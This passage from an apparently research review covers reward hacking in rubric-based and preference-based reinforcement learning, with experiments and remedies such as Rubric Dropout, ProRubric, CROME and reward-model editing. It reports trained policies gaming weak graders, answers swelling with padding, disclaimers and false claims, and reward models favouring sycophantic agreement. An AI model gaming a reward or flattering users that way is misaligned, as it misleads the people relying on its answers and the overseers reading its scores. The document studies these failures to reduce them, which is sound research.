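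### Whether the assumptions hold for text

Some qualities of text compete because an answer has a maximum length and its reader has limited patience, so extra detail leaves less room for everything else. Other qualities can improve together. For example, a policy that learns more medicine may become both more complete and more accurate, at least until it reaches the limits of what it can learn. People also don't always want more of a quality, such as detail in the answer to a yes-or-no question.

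The proof also requires the proxy to keep rising with every attribute it counts. The score from a checklist of yes-or-no criteria stops rising once an answer meets them all, so giving up more conciseness gains nothing. Learned reward models may depart from the theorem in another way, by giving some weight to a quality that no rater mentioned.

The theorem describes only where optimisation ends, not how quickly the uncounted attributes fall, and developers normally stop training well before the policy has found the highest possible score. For text, the theorem gives a reason to expect pressure on uncounted qualities, but experiments are needed to measure the damage.

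### Errors that testing can miss

Optimisation can cause harm even when the proxy includes everything people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute but trade one against another at the wrong rate. If people value 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, optimisation will tend to produce too much b. In one of the paper's examples, the objective of a restaurant's AI agent includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent still ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who are not satisfied at all.

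In general, when the attributes are bounded, any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the optimum of some proxy that rises with every attribute. This is true of all such states, even the one people like least. Optimising such a proxy never wastes resources, but how bad the optimum can be depends on which combinations of attributes are possible.

Cross and colleagues also examine what testing can rule out. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with the 0 going to the setting that makes two trains crash. The agent's values are the same except that it gives the crash a 1, so it will choose the crash even though it is right about the other three settings. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an agent that is wrong about just one of them would pass almost any test on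 a random sample.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, if a limit on the size and frequency of errors allows any error at all, some proxy satisfies it but is highest at the worst possible state. They construct this proxy by adding a spike to the correct values at that state, thin enough that random tests hardly ever hit it. They describe the construction as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people value. The proof shows only that bad proxies exist. Estimating how likely training is to produce one would require assumptions about which functions networks tend to learn.

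### Training a policy on a rubric

Rubrics provide a more direct test of what happens to qualities that are not scored, because anyone can read the scoring criteria. A *rubric* is a weighted list of written criteria that a grader, usually a language model, checks an answer against. One criterion might be that the answer lists at least three symptoms, and another that it recommends seeing a doctor.

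Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

where the weights of undesirable criteria count as positive numbers. The training data had no criteria of the undesirable kind, so the reward was simply the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two earns 0.8. If the answer also contains a false statement that none of the criteria cover, it still earns 0.8.

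The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection. The model generated 16 answers of up to 2,000 tokens for each question, and training increased the likelihood of answers that scored above the group's average. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

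This design separates two failures. In the first, the grader credits an answer with meeting a criterion it does not meet, which shows up when the panel applies the same rubric and disagrees. In the second, the grader applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important. To detect the second, the researchers had the panel compare answers with and without the rubric.

### Errors by the grader

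On the original model's answers to medical questions, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of the criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 8%. To see what training did with such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, the panel unanimously rejected:

| Run | First measurement | End of training |
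|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weaker grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weaker grader | 63% | 75% |

With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and did not trend upwards. With the weaker grader, the panel judged that most of what the policy learned to earn credit for late in training was not in its answers. In medical runs, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern as the one with 7 billion. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

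The panel makes mistakes too. Its members had F1 scores of about 80 out of 100 when measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, which is within the range of agreement between human graders. But an outside test supports the panel's verdicts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weaker grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

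Other teams have found the same divergence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had both the training judge and a stronger judge score it on harder questions throughout training. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) report that training reward rose while three stronger judges gave the policy lower and lower rubric scores. All the judges in these two comparisons used a rubric, so the results cannot show whether the rubrics left out something important. Some model-based graders have also accepted answers without the required content when given deliberately chosen inputs.

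### What the rubric left out

The clearest evidence of an incomplete rubric comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader. The panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. Without it, the same judges preferred the *original* model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without using the rubric:

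| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated the trained model higher on completeness but lower overall. The overall rating fell less with a stronger grader. In a comparison of all four runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weaker grader and by 0.95 with the stronger one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively.

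The judges worked without the rubric, but their prompt still defined each quality and told them to pay special attention to factual errors. It also told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model's shorter answers. The factual correctness scale also depended on the number of false claims, so an answer with twice as many claims could get a lower rating even if the same proportion were true. The instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but the size of the reversal probably depends on them. The comparison also included no judgements from doctors or patients.

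Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the criteria reward. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria for specific statements of fact made up about half of the total weight, and the rest of this group covered lists of items, disclaimers, topics and style. *Absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or of particular content, made up 8.6%. The researchers suggest this imbalance is hard to avoid because people can list the facts an answer should include far more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

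During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Because of the weights, the rise added about 13 points out of 100 to the reward and the fall subtracted about 0.2. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which went from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When the researchers followed each question through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The policy may therefore have made more false claims mainly because its answers were longer. For absence-based criteria, the correlation with length was close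 to zero.

These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have shown that presence-based criteria caused the decline. To test that, they would have to train policies on rubrics with different balances of criteria and compare the results. They also trained each setup only once, so they could not measure how much the outcome varies between runs.

The reversal was weaker when the comparison was repeated on HealthBench, whose rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of questions, and judges without it preferred the original on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the proposed explanation but doesn't test it, because the policy had trained on the RubricHub criteria. The HealthBench questions were also different, and the answers to them grew less during training.

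### Whether the reversal recurs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the closest replication. Its authors trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on rubrics, repeated each main setup three times, and had two judges compare the trained and original models without a rubric. The share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the *original* model was:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
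|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine therefore appears again with newer models and different judges, although the replication is not fully independent because both studies used criteria from RubricHub. Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and almost always preferred it in writing, so the reversal is not a general result of training on rubrics. In science, the result depends entirely on the judge.

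A second measure uses HealthBench criteria agreed on by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, instead of judges' overall preferences. The policy never trained on these criteria. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a further set of runs, more than half of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 training steps, without the early improvement seen in Neth's example.

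The authors blame the addition of criteria more than the criteria themselves. In a sum, several easy points can make up for missing the one decision that matters. They checked this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward:

| Edit | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
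| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did, so a policy that left it out would have lost almost no reward. This is stronger evidence about the incentive than a correlation from training, because the researchers edited the answers directly.

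A version trained to write answers 42% shorter scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, hardly better than 26.0, so length alone does not explain the fall either. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, without rewording them, raised the score to 34.9 and recovered about a third of the loss. Adding up separate criteria therefore seems to cause part of the loss in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for the rest. The edits give it some support, as the unnecessary test did not lower the score because no criterion ruled it out.

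## Trials of ways to reduce reliance on unlabelled features

A preference label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a remedy usually has to get it from another source. Researchers have asked people for their reasons, had language models write new training pairs, edited reward models after training, and changed how rubrics award credit.

### Asking people for their reasons

Each time people chose between two mushrooms, Peng and colleagues also asked them to say which had the better colour, shape and so on, and to describe in their own words which features had decided their choice. The researchers treated any feature missing from the description as irrelevant and added a copy of the pair with that feature's values swapped.

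Suppose a forager prefers a green, round, heavy mushroom to a brown, flat, light one and mentions only colour and shape. In the added pair, a green, round, *light* mushroom beats a brown, flat, *heavy* one. In a linear reward model, let a be the lead that colour and shape give the winner, and let w be what being heavier adds to the score. The loss over the two pairs is

−log σ(a + w) − log σ(a − w)

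This is lowest when w is zero, whatever the value of a. Training on the original pair alone would have given heaviness as much credit as colour. If a person leaves four features unmentioned and the mushrooms differ in all four, a program can swap them in 15 combinations, which together with the original make 16 training pairs from one choice.

Peng and colleagues first simulated people who always answered correctly when comparing mushrooms with six features. The reward model given both kinds of extra information needed the fewest comparisons, and the one given only choices needed the most. The difference was largest when only one feature mattered, because the simulated person then left the other five unmentioned. The researchers also tested flight booking, using descriptions written by real people, such as a request for "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each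 description into a list of relevant features, and the combined method again learned faster than the method that used only choices.

A study with 36 online participants, 12 in each group, gave similar results and also measured effort. Those who compared individual features found the task harder and took longer than those who only made choices. Those who compared features and also wrote descriptions reported no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. The group with the most work reported the smaller burden, which is odd and may be chance with groups this small. The participants worked from a reward function that the researchers gave them, so they knew exactly which features mattered. The study therefore does not test whether people can name the features behind their own preferences.

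People may also leave out a feature because it is obvious. Someone who picks a large fresh mushroom over a small rotten one might say only that it is bigger. Swapping freshness would then create a training pair in which a large rotten mushroom is preferred to a small fresh one. The measurements described earlier show that such omissions are common in captions and X-ray reports. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only values that occur in the pair, so nothing changes if both mushrooms are fresh. Their method also requires features that a program can swap cleanly, and they expect such swaps to be hard in text. For example, swapping toxicity between two answers would mean rewriting both.

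Highlighting the words that support a label is another way to give a reason. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers on 1,200 film reviews in which annotators had marked evidence such as "horrible". They tried two ways of using the highlights. A joint model predicts both the label and the highlighted words. An extraction model picks out the likely evidence and classifies the review from those words alone. They also tested language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table gives results for ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, as accuracy for reviews and tweets and as F1 for inference:

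| Test data | No highlights | Joint model | Extraction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews like those in training | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference, same source as training | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference, another source | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

A test on film reviews like those used in training would have shown no benefit. The extraction model discards everything it does not classify as evidence, so it comes closest to treating unhighlighted words as irrelevant. It had the largest gains on product and Yelp reviews and the largest losses on the inference data. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the results differed because annotators highlighted 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80% of those in the inference data. "Amazing" is a good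 sign in almost any review, whereas a word that signals a contradiction in one pair of sentences may signal agreement in another.

The amount of highlighting needed can be modest. The joint model scored 84.5 on Yelp with highlights on only a quarter of the film reviews, compared with 84.6 with highlights on all of them.

### Adding pairs that isolate a feature

A language model can also supply the reasons that preference labels leave out. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method in which a large language model lists the qualities that should decide a comparison, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these. An answer and its less accurate rewrite then form a new preference pair, with the original as the winner. The rewrite may also be shorter or less formal, so these pairs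 alone could still teach the reward model to favour length or formality.

To counter this, CROME attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer helps with that question, so neither should score higher. If the gap between their scores is d, the penalty is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training on tied pairs therefore shrinks the part of the score gap that does not depend on the question, and nobody has to list the features that cause it.

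Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for standard reward models built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Part of the test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
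| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

CROME's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety questions, and CROME did worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. The lead was larger with a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly, where CROME scored 87.8 and RRM scored 82.5.

The researchers also tested these direct-comparison models on reWordBench, which alters questions and answers in ways that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. CROME did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, although it had not trained on any of them. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unaltered test, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of CROME's advantage over RRM on the altered test therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the unaltered test, and only a small part from being less sensitive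 to irrelevant changes.

The results also depend on the model that writes the pairs. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller open model, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than transfer a strong model's knowledge. If the language model treats a confident tone as a mark of quality, CROME will train the reward model to favour it. The tied pairs also train the reward model to score answers equally only when the question is irrelevant to them, so it could still favour length when the answers address the question.

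A simpler proposal is to broaden the training set so that irrelevant features vary widely while the label stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues tested part of this idea by labelling each answer as tied with a paraphrase of itself. This beat training without tied pairs, but using the unrelated questions worked better on RewardBench. They suspect that paraphrasing sometimes accidentally changes an answer's quality and produces less variety than real use does.

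Earlier experiments show that adding variety to training data can also make models worse. Dasgupta and colleagues' networks became less reliable when shape varied in only one of two classes, so the variation probably has to cover both classes. Mao and colleagues added pairs in which changing the question reversed the preference, and ordinary training on these pairs lowered accuracy. None of these experiments varied many irrelevant features at once and then trained a policy on the resulting reward model.

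### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues removed a bias without retraining. To remove length bias, they collected correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model rewrite them at an average of 477 words. They subtracted the average hidden representation of the short answers from that of the long ones and scaled the difference to a unit vector, which gave a direction that separates long answers from short ones. For each new answer, they removed the part of the hidden representation that lies along this direction.

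The score is w·h, so the edit has the same effect as replacing the final weights w with

w − (w·p)p

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two hidden numbers, with weights w = (2, 5), and p is the direction of the first number. Removing p from w leaves (0, 5), so the score no longer depends on the first number. This helps if that number represents only length, but if it also represents thoroughness, the edit removes its contribution to the score for thoroughness too.

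The researchers tested whether each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit:

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
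| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The four newer models scored long correct answers too low. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The edit recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four. DeBERTa favoured long answers and apparently relied on little besides length, since it did no better than guessing once length no longer helped.

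The same method worked on hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the edit brought the loss close to zero. But the edit also weakened a useful preference for direct correct answers over hedged ones. On multiple-choice mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got right, it scored the direct answer higher every time before the edit, but only 60% of the time afterward.

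The right strength of removal differs between models. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence statement a reward model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether its chosen answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. A developer therefore needs some answers known to be correct or incorrect to set the strength.

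The method did not correct sycophancy. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 76% of the time before the edit and 89% after it. When the model was wrong and the user was right, it agreed with the user 96% of the time before the edit and 28% after it. The researchers conclude that harmful and helpful agreement are too closely linked in the hidden representation for one direction to separate them.

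Each reward model also chose the best of 64 answers. The edit raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On open-ended questions, the edited model's choices beat the original's for four of the five models, after an adjustment for length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edited model's choices won only 46% of the time. The edit needs only a few hundred examples per bias, but its benefits for strong reward models are small.

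Fein and colleagues have to choose which bias to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, automate that choice, though people still draw up the list of candidates, which includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each feature, the method learns a detector and finds the direction C in which the hidden representation changes along with it. The edited weights are

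w − λ × (w·C)/(C·C) × C

where λ sets the strength. The method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs no preference labels for this step, and 100 answers per subset were enough to reproduce the full-data choice in 89% of trials.

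The table gives average accuracy over five reward models on three tests of bias, compared with RRM and with further training on rewritten pairs:

| Test | Original | RRM | Rewritten pairs | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

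The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from human comparisons to set style against people's preferences. The original models did much worse than chance on it, and the edited ones did about as well as chance. The edits therefore removed much of the models' harmful preference, but on average the models still could not recognise the better answer in these pairs.

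The team also trained policies on the original and edited versions of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. Training Qwen3-4B on the original version lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words and barely changed their quality, from 4.24 to 4.29. Training it on the edited version led to answers of 285 words with a quality of 4.53. A small Llama policy's answers were of the same quality with both versions, but shorter and less sycophantic with the edited one. These results are stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, because the policies could have learned to exploit any remaining biases during training.

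### Changing how a rubric awards credit

When a policy is trained on a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion keeps earning credit. For example, opening every answer with a tidy summary may always satisfy "well-organized". To counter this, Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

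The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, at their peak and averaged over the last third of training:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so dropout is most useful to developers who cannot afford those checks. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the late gains from dropout ranged from 0 to 5.3 points.

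Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria. If three criteria measure the same thing, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues report a further improvement from a variant that drops similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time.

Random omission does not change which criteria the rubric contains or, on average, their relative importance, so the policy still receives no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

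The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric, changes the sum itself. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups. In medical triage these cover ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what to do next. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria. If the policy meets criteria independently of one another, the value of becoming more likely to meet one is proportional to

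group's share of the total weight × chances of meeting each of the group's other criteria

In a group of three equally weighted criteria, if the policy meets two with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, progress on the third is worth 3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45 times what it would be in an ordinary sum. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 times what it would be in that sum. The reward therefore favours completing a group over collecting easy points from several groups.

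Grouping alone cannot penalise something that no criterion mentions, so the language model also gives each group a failure clause. If an answer commits the failure, such as delaying urgent care, it loses the group's credit. In the answer-editing test described earlier, recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. Naming a relevant item without analysing it still raised the ProRubric reward by 2.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the summed reward.

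After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored:

| Training | Ordinary HealthBench rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 29.5 to 45.8, but the model still did much worse on them than before training. Training it to imitate the example answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, left it above the untrained model on these criteria and about level with ProRubric on HealthBench. Imitation did worse on medical exam questions (59.5 against 65.1) and slightly worse on average over seven benchmarks. For medical advice, imitation without optimising the rubric score may therefore have been the best remedy in this study.

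### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Many of these remedies weaken a reward model's preference for a particular feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this can push the policy towards a different unwanted feature. The features are often correlated, so changing the reward for one also changes how much of another the policy produces.

A small example shows how. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each unit of length and one for each unit of confidence. In the starting policy's answers, both features follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, with k set to 1, training shifts the average of each feature by

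its variance × its own weight + covariance × the other feature's weight

Length and confidence each rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a developer removes the reward for length, average length falls by 0.5 instead, and confidence rises by 1. The rise in confidence doubles even though its weight has not changed. If length and confidence were unrelated in the starting policy, removing the reward for length would not affect confidence, which would rise by 1 either way.

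Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by what happens to the policy's real quality and to other unwanted features:

| Real quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Scores on a fixed set of test answers provably cannot always distinguish success from harmful substitution or overcorrection. The proof uses four cases with the same test answers, reward model, correction and true rewards, but different starting policies. Any statistic calculated from the test answers is the same in all four cases, but the outcomes differ. Measuring real quality and the other features in policies trained before and after the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This second theorem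 follows almost directly from the definitions. The practical difficulty is measuring real quality and knowing which features to track.

To look for substitution in practice, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, minus a penalty for each token. They ran each setting four times:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
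| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. It is weaker evidence that the policy exchanged length for confidence, because stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers may have been less accurate for other reasons. The penalty may also have overcorrected, since this reward model already scored long correct answers too low in the mathematics tests of Fein and colleagues.

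A second experiment shows that a test can mislead when it pools answers to different questions. On pooled answers, an existing correction for length reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same question, and in those comparisons all four of the newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. With one of the five reward models, the accuracy of the chosen answers on mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

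Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias. In five of them, real quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five tested the direction-removal method of Fein and colleagues, three of whom worked on this review. Another 12 reported better quality after optimisation but did not track a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimisation. The review therefore shows that the evidence for these methods is incomplete, but it does not show that most of them cause substitution.

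The argument applies most directly to edits that weaken named features, as in Fein's and Liu's work. Editing several features at once leaves fewer for the policy to exploit, but training can still push it toward a feature outside the list. In Liu's policy training, the ratings covered quality, verbosity and sycophancy, so a rise in unjustified confidence could have gone unnoticed unless it lowered the quality rating.

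Peng's swaps are less exposed in the mushroom task, because the researchers know all six features and can swap every one that a person leaves out. No comparable list exists for text. CROME and the rubric methods do not subtract a named feature, so the classification does not fit them neatly. But a policy can still exploit whatever they leave uncorrected, and only tests on optimised answers can reveal it. The trials differ in how far they went:

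| Trial | Optimisation before the test | Measured on the resulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | None | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Choosing the best of several answers | GPT-4's preference, safety, mathematics |
| Fein and colleagues | Choosing the best of 64 answers | Preference adjusted for length, mathematics |
| Liu and colleagues | Choosing the best of up to 256 answers, and policy training | Quality, verbosity, sycophancy |
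| Yang and colleagues | Policy training | A stronger judge's rubric score |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Policy training | Physicians' criteria, seven benchmarks |

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, either by choosing the best of many answers or by doing a short training run. Researchers should report correctness along with any change in length, confidence and sycophancy. Finding no substitution would rule it out only among the features they measured.
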